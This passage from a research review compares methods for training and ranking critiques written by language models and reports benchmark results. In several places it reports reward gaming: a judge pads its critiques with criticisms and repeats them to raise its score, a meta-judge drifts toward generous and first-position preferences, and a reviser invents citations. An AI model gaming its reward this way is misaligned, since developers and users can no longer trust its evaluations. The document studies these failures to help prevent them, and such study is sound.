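| Critic | Rating of critiques (1–10) | Correlation with human scores | Rating of revisions (1–10) | Correct revisions, math and code |
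| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.71 | 58.15 | 5.78 | 19.33% |
| Reinforcement learning, checked pairs | 6.07 | 63.28 | 6.33 | 19.26% |
| Reinforcement learning, unchecked pairs | 4.84 | 63.05 | 5.99 | 18.79% |

With unchecked pairs, reinforcement learning made the critiques worse than before, so a severity gap of more than 5 wasn't enough to produce a useful reward in this experiment.

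The check barely affected the correlation between the critic's overall grades for responses and human grades. That isn't surprising, since the preference pairs leave out the critic's overall grades, according to the preprint by Lan and colleagues.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote slightly better revisions from the unchecked critic's critiques than from the imitation-only critic's (5.99 against 5.78), even though GPT-4 rated the unchecked critic's critiques almost a full point lower. Critiques that GPT-4 rates lower can evidently be more useful to the reviser (the model that rewrites the response).

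Lan and colleagues blame the drop on noisy pairs, which they think made reinforcement learning unstable. Omissions in the critiques could be another cause. The severity totals favor critiques that say little, and a judge comparing them with a human-written critique would notice what is missing. Counting the critique units each critic writes would help separate the two explanations.

This evidence comes from one ablation with one base model, InternLM2-7B-Chat-SFT. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team repeated the training. The unchecked dataset was also presumably larger. The team didn't try selecting pairs by revisions alone, so the ablation can't show whether the severity totals were needed.

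Results by subject suggest that the check depends on how accurately the revisions are scored. With checked pairs, reinforcement learning raised GPT-4's rating of critiques by about a point in mathematics, from 4.64 to 5.70 for solutions in words and from 5.21 to 6.21 for solutions written as programs. Ratings for critiques of code changed little, rising from 4.72 to 4.87 when the critic saw the results of running the code and falling from 5.56 to 5.33 when it didn't. Lan and colleagues describe using exact answers only for mathematics, so the reward model presumably scored the rewritten code, although they consider reward models unreliable on code.

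### Rewarding a critique by its revisions alone

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, do without an error sum. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), rewards a critique according to how often its revisions beat the original response. A critic writes four critiques of each response, and the model that wrote the response revises it five times from each one. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct then compares every revision with the original, once in each order, because judges can favor a text for its position. The critique's utility is the average result over M revisions:

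utility = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_M) / M,

where s_j is 1 if the judge prefers revision j to the original, 0.5 if it considers them equally good, and 0 if it prefers the original.

Take the response about the Moon landing again. Critique A found both flaws, D found only the wrong astronaut, and B contained a false alarm and a wrong description. With invented results for five revisions each, the utilities might be:

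| Critique | Better | Equal | Worse | Utility | Severity total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |

Utility ranks the empty critique well below A, while the severity totals do not. But utility can't distinguish A from D, because a revision only has to fix one flaw to beat the original. MultiCritique's check compares the rewrites' scores, so it can in principle distinguish a response with one flaw fixed from one with both fixed.

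RCO doesn't train a critique reward model. It adjusts the critic directly, so that the probability of each critique approaches

new probability = original probability × e^(utility/β) / Z,

where β is 0.1 and Z is a normalizing constant, which the team estimates from the four critiques. The size of the gap therefore matters, unlike in MultiCritique's loss. An extra 0.1 of utility multiplies a critique's relative probability by e, or about 2.7. The constant also cancels any benefit that all four critiques share, such as the improvement a reviser would have made anyway.

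For comparison, Yu and colleagues had the same Qwen model choose the better of two critiques directly and trained critics on those preferences with DPO. They tested both methods on 2,500 new requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the average utility, multiplied by 100:

| Critic | Before training | Direct preferences | RCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
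| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

RCO has an advantage on this measure because it trains for utility, so tests with known answers are more convincing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revisions based on RCO's critiques were correct 4.5 to 10.2 percentage points more often than revisions based on directly preferred critiques, depending on the critic.

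The comparison still changes two things at once, since RCO learns from numerical utilities with a squared-error loss, while the alternative learns from pairs with DPO. It also does not test MultiCritique's ranking, because Qwen compared whole critiques rather than adding up their errors.

### Do people prefer the critiques that help most?

Three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 responses, and separately compared the revisions that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote from those critiques. Each cell shows how often they preferred RCO's version and how often the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

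| RCO compared with | Critiques | Revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same critic before training | 48.0% to 17.0% | 49.0% to 26.5% |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 66.0% to 15.5% | 43.0% to 23.5% |
| Training on direct preferences | 38.0% to 29.5% | 47.5% to 27.0% |

Of the three alternatives to RCO, training on direct preferences produced the critiques that did best against RCO's. But the revisions based on those critiques did no better than the other alternatives' revisions, and RCO's revisions led all three by about 20 points. On question answering, the students even preferred the directly trained critic's critiques (40.0% to 32.5%) but still preferred RCO's revisions (47.5% to 37.5%). That result covers only 40 responses, so it could be chance.

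A thorough critique may impress a reader but still be hard to act on. Yu and colleagues found that the directly trained critic often gave a richer analysis but vaguer suggestions. In one case, it recommended citing academic studies, and the reviser made some up.

The students also agreed more often about revisions (73.5% to 79.5% of the time, depending on the pair of students) than about critiques (58.5% to 63%). This supports the reasoning behind the revision check, since labels that people agree on are likely to be less noisy. But Saunders and colleagues found no such gap between critiques and summaries.

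### When the reviser hides the difference

A revision can expose an omission in a critique, because a reviser told only about the wrong astronaut may leave the wrong ocean in place. But MultiCritique uses revisions only to discard pairs, never to reverse them. If a short critique beats a thorough one on severity but produces worse rewrites, MultiCritique discards the pair, so the reward model still has no direct examples of a critique losing because of what it left out.

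How much an omission affects the revision also depends on the reviser. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the sizes of the critic and the reviser separately, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On the four tasks scored in percentages, changing the critic's size changed the score by 4 to 9 points, while changing the reviser's size changed it by 13 to 50. Larger critics mainly found more errors. In one example, the smallest critic noticed that a planned meeting was too short, and the largest also noticed that another meeting fell outside the person's available hours. The revisers often failed to use these additional findings.

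Weak revisers can also make answers worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse on average than the originals. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser failed when given the largest critic's critiques. In 41, the reviser changed correct parts of the answer even though the critique wasn't misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the largest reviser ignored. The sample included only failures, so it shows why revisions go wrong but not how often they do.

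A weak reviser may be better at exposing false alarms, because it acts on them, but worse at showing the value of an accurate critique. MultiCritique's four revisers are all about the same size, so averaging over them doesn't balance these effects.

Larger models can also fail to improve a response after feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models as large as Claude 3.7 resist external feedback, and that neither the model's confidence nor the difficulty of the reasoning explains this resistance. In *Seq@K* (2026), some revisions satisfied every point of the feedback but failed because they broke something that had been right.

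Strong revisers pose the opposite problem, since they can repair flaws that the critique never mentioned. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. They gave an 8-billion-parameter reviser the same first drafts with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Gain in score |
| --- | --- |
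| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| Critique of this response | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain came without any critique. This shared improvement doesn't favor either critique in MultiCritique's check, but if the reviser fixes the same flaws whichever critique it gets, the two averages converge and chance decides which is higher. RCO's scores can differ less between critiques when revisions usually beat the original anyway. Yu and colleagues measured a utility of 87.5 without any critique when LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct was the reviser.

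Yet the choice of critic still mattered with that strong reviser. Its utility was 89.1 to 93.6 with the five RCO-trained critics and 80.4 to 84.8 with those trained on direct preferences, which was worse than with no critique at all. With the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, RCO's advantage over direct preferences was less than 2 points for three of the five critics. If this holds more generally, the revisions from MultiCritique's small revisers may not have reflected real differences between critiques.

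The number of rewrites matters too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge preferred responses improved in two stages with user feedback to a one-stage baseline without feedback, by 51.0% to 37.6%. When the baseline also got two stages, the judge preferred the baseline, by 57.3% to 28.9%. A test of whether a critique helps therefore needs a control with the same number of rewrites and no critique.

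### The reward model's preferences

The revision check also depends on which responses the response reward model scores highly. If it gives long answers higher scores, critiques that ask for more detail will tend to win. For example, the suggestion to describe a battle would lengthen the response by the Viking Bjorn Ironside whether or not the user wanted that. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that revision quality is only a proxy for critique quality and that the reward model's accuracy may vary by task. They also used the same reward model to sort most of the original responses by quality, so any bias in its scores affects both steps.

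Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by training the LLaMA-3-8B critic with six judges. Five of them picked the better response on RewardBench between 69.7% and 90.1% of the time, yet the resulting utilities were all between 82.6 and 84.7. The sixth, PairRM, was right only 54.2% of the time, close to chance, and the utility was 77.5, still above the 75.8 before training. Random mistakes probably partly cancel out over several revisions and thousands of responses. A bias that the judges share would not, and this test could miss it because GPT-4, the final judge, may have it too.

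Some evidence suggests that judges recognize when a revision fixes the problem. In the study of user feedback, the judge preferred the revision with feedback 95.2% of the time when only that revision had fixed the problem. Over all cases, its preferences were almost even (42.9% to 40.6%).

Where tests exist, a developer can use them instead of the reward model, as Xie and colleagues did with CTRL. The same approach would suit the coding requests in MultiCritique.

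### Scoring the critique and the revision together

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues try to give a critique credit only for the improvements it caused. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the response, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, whether that aspect of the response improved, and whether the revision still fits the request. It gives a single score from 1 to 10, which is the reward for training the critic. If a critique mentions only the astronaut and the reviser corrects the response's mistake about the ocean, the critique shouldn't get credit for that correction.

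This reward produced the gain of 2.78 points on WritingBench. Rewarding only the improvement in the response gave 2.11, and rewarding only the quality of the critique gave 1.90. To check that the scores didn't depend on one judge, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore critiques for 200 requests. The two judges agreed on the best of four critiques for 89.5% of the requests, though they could still share a bias.

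Other experiments also favor judging a critique by both its verdict and the revision it leads to. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which concerns web pages, rewarding a critic for both correct verdicts and helpful revisions worked better than rewarding either alone. Introducing the two rewards in stages also worked better than using both from the start. Xi and colleagues likewise first train the critic to give correct verdicts, then add a reward for revisions. *RefCritic* (2025) reports better revisions when training includes a revision reward. MultiCritique also judges the critique before the revision, but its first step adds up errors in the critique instead of checking a verdict against a known answer.

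The best critique may depend on which model revises with it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different reviser, and used their critiques to improve Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. MultiCritique's check could therefore favor critiques that suit small revisers. At least some of the benefit carries over to larger ones, since the rise in revision ratings from 5.78 to 6.33 came from a 70-billion-parameter reviser.

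## How else can critiques be ranked automatically?

Adding up errors requires a judge that can label every critique unit, and ranking by revision requires dozens of rewrites. Other methods check whether a critique reaches the right conclusion, have a model pick the better of two critiques, or measure how closely a critique matches a human-written one. Researchers developed most of these methods to train judges, which are models that write a critique and then give a verdict, such as a grade for one response or a choice between two.

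### Agreement with a known verdict

If people have already chosen between two responses, a developer can have a model critique both of them many times and check which critiques reach the same choice. *J4R* (2025) uses a simple version of this as a baseline. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes 20 critiques of each response pair. One critique with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict then form a pair for DPO. When all 20 reach the same verdict, as they do for very easy and very hard comparisons, no pair can be formed and the judge trains on the verdict alone.

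*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) uses similar pairs, but a critique can also lose for not stating a clear preference. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge, which had the best results on 10 of 13 benchmarks. The published version (2025) lists 680,000 training examples. Some of the preference pairs train the judge to reach accurate verdicts, while others train it to write useful critiques or to recognize good and bad responses.

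The known verdict can also be a grade. In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected human-rated texts and asked GPT-4 to assess each one ten times, writing an analysis and then a rating. They favored texts for which GPT-4's most common rating was close to the human one. An assessment with the most common rating became the chosen critique, and one with a different rating became the rejected critique. If GPT-4 gave the Moon response a 3 six times, a 4 three times and a 1 once, an assessment with a 3 would be chosen over one with a 4 or a 1.

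Themis also uses the gap between the two ratings as a loss margin, so the assessment with a 1 has to lose by more than one with a 4. The average correlation with human ratings on six datasets was 0.508 after imitation alone, 0.528 after ordinary DPO and 0.542 with the margin. GPT-4 scored 0.521. This is some evidence that margins help when the items compared are critiques, but the test measures only the accuracy of the ratings, and an analysis could be wrong even when its rating is right.

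Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided human preferences by constructing pairs of responses in which they already knew which response was better. A model answers the user's request, then changes the request slightly and answers the new version. If the user asked about Apollo 11, the second answer might be a good account of Apollo 13 but a bad answer to the original request. The judge writes 15 critiques of each pair, and the team keeps one with the right verdict for fine-tuning. They discard critiques with the wrong verdict, so the method produces no critique pairs.

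Five rounds raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model on human-labeled data from HelpSteer2 gave 85.6%. On MT-Bench, the five rounds raised agreement with human preferences only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critique can reach the right verdict by luck. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The first response lists several causes, while the second mainly blames Louis XVI's weakness. The judge's critique describes both as factually correct and rates the first higher for its structure. A human critic also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical inaccuracies.

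The team measured how often judges reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons on HelpSteer3, a dataset of response pairs with human critiques. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. These figures may be too high, because a critique that gave a valid reason still counted as flawed if it didn't match the human critique closely enough.

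Rates like these aren't surprising when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge correctly identifies the difference between the responses in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40. It gets about 80 verdicts right, about 20 of them by luck. If it had to pick one of five grades and guessed evenly among them, it would get about 68 right, only about 8 of them by luck. Themis should have less of this problem than methods that choose between two responses. On mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely produces the right answer, the team found very few right answers with flawed reasoning.

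Critiques with wrong verdicts were almost always flawed, so the rejected critique in a pair is usually a bad one. The chosen critique, however, may be no better apart from its verdict. Verdicts also can't be used to rank critiques that reach the same conclusion. For example, critiques A and B of the Moon response both conclude that it contains errors, although A is accurate and B makes two false claims.

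### Comparing whole critiques

A model can instead compare two critiques directly, as the CriticGPT contractors did. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write the responses, critique them and compare its own critiques:

1. The model writes seven responses to each request and 11 critiques of each response. Every critique ends with a score out of 5.
2. For each request, the team selects the response whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
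3. The model, now acting as a meta-judge, compares the critiques of that response two at a time, in both orders.
4. An Elo calculation turns the results into a score for each critique. The critique with the highest score is chosen and the one with the lowest is rejected. The team drops pairs in which the chosen critique is too long.
5. The model trains with DPO on these critique pairs and on response pairs ranked by its own scores.

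Suppose the meta-judge picks critique A of the Moon response over B and C in both orders, but between B and C it picks whichever comes first. A is the chosen critique. B and C tie, so the method picks one at random as the rejected critique.

After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests that adjusts for response length. The same procedure without critique pairs reached 35.5%. The effect on judging was less clear. The final model chose the same response as GPT-4 in 57.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% for the model trained without critique pairs and 56.0% for the original model. The test had only 170 pairs, so these differences could be chance.

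The meta-judge's biases grew during training. When two critiques gave different scores, the initial meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. When the scores were equal, it picked the first critique 48% of the time before that round and 88% after. Training on these preferences made the judge more generous, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The team trained on critique pairs in only the first two rounds, and cites the bias toward one position as an obstacle to further improvement. A preference for generous critiques would be especially harmful when training a critic, because it would reward leaving out flaws.

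*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) uses a narrower check. Its verifier reviews a mathematical proof, lists the problems and gives a grade. If the reward depended only on the grade, the verifier could report nonexistent problems in a faulty proof and still get full reward. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade, and its assessment also counts toward the verifier's reward.

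Meta-verification is meant to catch false alarms that a verdict alone may not reveal. A similar check of critique B should catch the claim that the Moon landing was in 1968. But the check starts from the problems the critique reports, so it may miss a problem the critique leaves out, unless the omission makes the grade too generous.

### Matching critiques to human ones

A written human critique gives the judge something to check against. The team behind *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested how much this helps by labeling 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 as correct or incorrect. They then had three models assess the critiques in two ways. As meta-judges, the models decided directly whether each critique was correct. For matching, they listed the main points of the critique and of a human critique, and the team computed F1 from the overlap. The number of correct assessments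 was:

| Model | Meta-judge | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

GPT-4o mini did much worse than random guessing as a meta-judge, so it must have made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, perhaps by accepting most of the flawed critiques. The sample is small, and the matching method had an advantage because it used a human critique.

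The team used the matching score directly in the reward for training a judge, without forming critique pairs. A critique with the wrong verdict gets 0. One with the right verdict gets 1, plus a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. The F1 formula is the same as MetaCritique's, but here a person wrote the reference critique.

If a human critic of the Moon response mentioned only the wrong astronaut and the wrong ocean, the F1 scores would match those in the MetaCritique example. Critique A would get the bonus, and so would critique D, which corrects only the astronaut. Critique C would not, because its F1 is exactly 0.5.

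This method can count a sound point as a false alarm because the human critic didn't mention it. Suppose critique E corrects both flaws and adds four important, accurate points that the human critic missed. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 2/6, so its F1 is 0.5, the same as critique C's. The studies of peer review showed that human critics often miss things, so this could happen regularly.

The judge also learned to exploit the score. When the team used recall alone, the judge wrote far too many criticisms, since each one was another chance to match a human point. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. With F1, the judge began repeating the same criticisms after long training, so the team had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition first.

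Only 36,255 of the 164,062 response pairs in the main experiment had human critiques. For the rest, the team trained a reward model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the request, the two responses and the judge's critique. MetaRM is a critique reward model in that it scores critiques, but it learns from numerical targets instead of critique pairs. The team kept updating it as the judge's writing changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during training. Giving the bonus only for pairs with human critiques worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone, which the team attributes to inconsistent rewards.

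A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the full method averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper reports 64.8%, but that average leaves out one benchmark.) The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to revise programs, 87.2% passed the tests in HumanEval+, a set of coding problems, compared with 82.3% using critiques from the judge trained on verdicts alone.

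### Turning human critiques into checklists

*EnGRICH* goes further in reusing human critiques. Its training data contain 12,000 response pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover. A smaller model learns to write such checklists for new response pairs, and another learns to mark each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is

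score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

For the Moon response, a checklist would contain the wrong astronaut and the wrong ocean. The critiques would score as follows:

| Critique | Covered | Missing | Misstated | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

C and D tie even though C contains a false alarm, because the false claim about 1968 doesn't match any point on the checklist. A critique could cover every point, report ten nonexistent flaws and still score 1 under this formula. MultiCritique, by contrast, penalizes invented flaws but ignores omissions. A developer could combine the two methods by subtracting a penalty from this score for each reported flaw that a judge finds false.

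EnGRICH does use critique pairs, but to train the model that writes the checklists. For each pair, the reward is

log sigmoid(score of better critique − score of worse critique),

averaged over all the pairs for the same two responses. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the sign reversed and checklist scores in place of a reward model's outputs. For the 12,000 examples with human critiques, a critique with the right verdict ranks above one with the wrong verdict, and a checklist based on the human critique ranks those with equally good verdicts. For the other 48,000, only the verdict counts, so critiques with lucky verdicts can again rank too high.

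The judge itself trains directly on the checklist score, which it receives as a bonus for critiques with the right verdict. When all of its critiques of a response pair reach the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using the marked checklist, without being told which response is better. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original.

The team tested the method on seven benchmarks with two base models. They also trained judges with the matching method from the January 2026 paper, including its MetaRM:

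| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Verdicts only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Matching and MetaRM | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The matching method performed almost the same as training on verdicts alone, although it had helped by nearly 2 points in the original paper, which used more data and a different base model. EnGRICH gained about 3 points over verdicts alone. Most of this gain remained without the revision step, whose removal lowered the average for Gemma3-12B from 70.3 to 69.3. But freezing the checklist writer after its initial training on human critiques lowered the average to 66.7, below the result for verdicts alone.

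The critiques improved as well. With Gemma3-12B, 17.1% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 25.8% without the checklist score in the reward. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques by comparing them with human ones, so these figures share the limitations of matching.

### Ranking a tutor's feedback

A tutor's reply to a student's mistake is also a critique. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained reward models on pairs of such replies. They started with about 1,600 replies that people had already labeled for eight qualities, and gave points for the qualities instead of subtracting points for errors. Locating the mistake, giving guidance and being coherent earn 1 point each. Noticing that there is a mistake and making the next step clear earn 0.5 each, not revealing the answer and sounding human earn 0.25 each,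 and an encouraging tone earns 0.05. Partial success usually earns half the points. The maximum is 4.55, but omissions lower the score, so a reply that fails to locate the mistake can get at most 3.55.

In one example, a student answers 99 for 6 × 9 + 2. One reply reminds the student to multiply before adding and scores 4.55. Another praises the attempt, asks about the first step and scores 3.30. Annotators preferred the second reply because it guided the student toward finding the mistake, but the first would probably be more useful to a model revising its own answer. Even an accurate total can produce the wrong ranking if the weights don't fit the purpose of the critique.

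The annotations also provide direct evidence on how far apart two totals should be before the feedback is paired. Annotators were more consistent when the gap was wide, but even then the totals were sometimes wrong. Four annotators compared the same 86 pairs of replies. On the 22 pairs whose totals differed by more than 0.5, all four agreed, and their choices matched the totals 88% of the time. On the closer pairs, Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.62.

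Language models were less reliable at comparing whole replies. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, depending on the model and the instructions. Petukhova and Kochmar therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies to make them better or worse in a particular way, such as by locating the mistake more precisely. The intended order of each pair is then known in advance, much as the CriticGPT team already knew about the inserted bugs. Two annotators agreed with the intended order for 97% and 92% of the pairs they checked.

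The reward models are separate networks trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. On 414 human-labeled pairs, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was 68% accurate when trained on the weighted totals. Adding pairs in which the rewrite located the mistake better raised this to 74%, compared with 64% for a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. Two larger base models reached only 70% with the same added pairs. Petukhova and Kochmar compared several data combinations on these same 414 pairs, so the best result probably overstates the benefit.

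Of the methods in this section, the tutoring work is the closest to MultiCritique in training a separate reward model on ranked pairs of feedback. The table compares it with the others:

| Method | What makes a critique better | Human data | Catches false alarms? | Catches omissions? | Separate reward model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known verdict | Its verdict is right | Preferences or ratings; none for constructed pairs | Only if they change the verdict | Only if they change the verdict | No |
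| Meta-judge | A model prefers it | None for the comparisons | If the model notices | If the model notices | No |
| Meta-verification | The problems it reports are real and justify its grade | Expert assessments | Yes | Only through the grade | Yes, the meta-verifier |
| Matching | It makes the same main points as a person | Written critiques | Yes, along with sound points the person left out | If the person mentioned the flaw | Only for data without human critiques |
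| Checklist | It covers the listed points correctly | Some written critiques, more preferences | Only misstated points on the list | If the flaw is on the list | No, a checklist writer and a checker |
| Tutoring qualities | It has a higher weighted total | Labels for eight qualities | Partly | Yes, for the student's mistake | Yes |

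## How do reward models trained on critiques and on responses compare?

A response reward model ranks answers to a request, while a critique reward model ranks reviews of one answer, so their accuracies aren't comparable. A model that ranks 85% of critique pairs correctly may be better at its job than one that ranks 90% of response pairs correctly, because the critique pairs may be harder. Difficulty also depends on how the test makers chose the pairs. If they kept only pairs of critiques with very different severity scores, even a mediocre model would do well.

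A fair comparison would train both kinds of reward model from the same base model, on the same number of pairs labeled by the same judge, and test each on both tasks. No published study appears to have done this, but two have tested parts of it.

### The closest comparisons

Petukhova and Kochmar's tutoring study tested how well a general-purpose reward model trained on responses could rank feedback. It picked the better tutor reply 64% of the time, so training on responses carried over to feedback to some extent. But a model one-sixteenth the size reached up to 74% after training on feedback itself. Tutoring also has unusual goals, and a general-purpose reward model is unlikely to have learned to prefer a reply that withholds the answer.

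Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, tested the opposite direction, whether training on critique pairs helps a model judge responses. Their generative reward model critiques two responses and then picks one. To make critique pairs, they had the base model critique each pair of responses eight times. When the eight verdicts disagreed, they paired a critique that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict. They then trained Qwen3-4B on three datasets and tested it on RewardBench and RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of real-world task:

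| Training data | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13,700 response pairs | 84.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 17,100 response pairs | 85.0 | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| 13,700 response pairs and 3,400 critique pairs | 85.3 | 75.3 | 80.3 |

With the total held at 17,100 pairs, using critique pairs for a fifth of the data raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, mostly because of a gain on RMB. Accuracy peaked at this share and was slightly lower when critique pairs made up a third of the data.

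The gain is small, and the paper gives no error ranges. The untrained model also averaged 77.6, so training on the first 13,700 response pairs had not raised the average on these two benchmarks. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the paper contains two different sets of scores for training on response pairs alone. The model trained on mixed data scored 80.5, which is higher than the 79.5 in one set but lower than the 81.2 in the other. The set with 79.5 matches the untrained model's scores in the main results, so it may be a copying mistake.

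These critique pairs also differ from MultiCritique's because the two critiques in each pair reach opposite verdicts on the same two responses. Each pair therefore encodes the response label, and a model can rank the critiques just by identifying the better response. In MultiCritique, both critiques may correctly conclude that a response is faulty, as A and B do for the Moon response, in which case the reward model has to evaluate their specific claims to rank them.

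Qin and colleagues also trained a model only on critique pairs and used it to choose among critiques. The judge first writes eight critiques of two responses. The critique it generated with the highest confidence becomes the reference, and the model compares each of the other seven with it. The final verdict is the majority verdict among the winning critiques. These final verdicts were consistently more accurate when the comparisons were made by a model trained on both critique pairs and response pairs. Training on response pairs seems to help with ranking critiques, but the mixed model was also trained on five times as much data.

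### What training against MultiCritique's reward model achieved

Lan and colleagues don't report how often their critique reward model ranks a new pair correctly, though they could have measured this by setting aside some of their 19,700 pairs. They also leave out benchmarks that test choosing the better of two responses. Their critics grade one response at a time, which Lan and colleagues consider much harder than choosing between two, so they regard such benchmarks as unfair to their models.

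The paper's results on CriticEval and CriticBench also leave out response reward models. CriticEval rates written critiques, which a response reward model doesn't produce. CriticBench requires judging whether a single answer is correct, and a reward has no fixed cutoff for correctness. The paper therefore has no test that works for both kinds of reward model.

That leaves indirect evidence, from the critic that trained against the reward model:

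| Measure | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | GPT-4-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with human grades of responses | 58.15 | 63.28 | 76.09 |
| Rating of critiques (1–10) | 5.71 | 6.07 | 7.90 |
| Rating of revisions (1–10) | 5.78 | 6.33 | 7.71 |
| Correct revisions, math and code | 19.33% | 19.26% | 26.88% |
| CriticBench F1 | 75.15 | 75.66 | 78.75 |

The better ratings for critiques and revisions suggest that the reward model ranks critiques better than chance, since random rankings would give the critic no useful direction. The ratings don't show how much better. Reinforcement learning averages over thousands of rewards, so a critic can improve under a mediocre reward model if the model's mistakes are random. A critic can also get worse under an accurate reward model if it learns to write a type of critique that the model overrates.

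The correlation with human grades is especially uninformative, because it rose almost as much with the reward model trained on unchecked pairs, even though that model made the written critiques worse. GPT-4 rated the critiques and also labeled the errors in the training pairs, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences. CriticEval's human-written reference critiques limit this effect.

Lan and colleagues attribute the small gain on CriticBench to a ceiling, since even GPT-4 scores only 78.75. The results by subject don't fit this explanation well:

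| CriticBench subject | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | GPT-4-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 89.49 | 89.36 | 92.55 |
| Commonsense | 62.60 | 60.56 | 71.56 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 57.04 | 61.51 | 90.75 |
| Algorithms | 51.85 | 57.76 | 63.51 |
| Code | 79.51 | 79.32 | 91.36 |

The critic had plenty of room to improve in symbolic reasoning and code. Imitation alone also brought another model of about the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to an overall score of 79.04. The critic improved by 4 to 6 points in symbolic reasoning and algorithms, lost 2 points in commonsense reasoning and barely changed in the other two categories, so most of the effect of reinforcement learning is not visible in the overall score.

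Critique quality rose by about a point in mathematics but fell slightly in one of the two code settings. Without the reward model's accuracy by subject, we can't tell whether it is worse at judging critiques of code. The better critiques of mathematics didn't raise the share of correct revisions. Lan and colleagues attribute this to unstable evaluation of revisions in mathematics and code. Another possibility is that GPT-4 rated the new critiques higher even though they were no more useful to a reviser.

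Training the same critic against an ordinary response reward model would be a more informative test. The reward model would treat "critique this answer" as the request and the critique as the response. If the critic improved as much as it does with the reward model trained on critiques, the 19,700 critique pairs would have added little.

### Do critics become better judges of responses?

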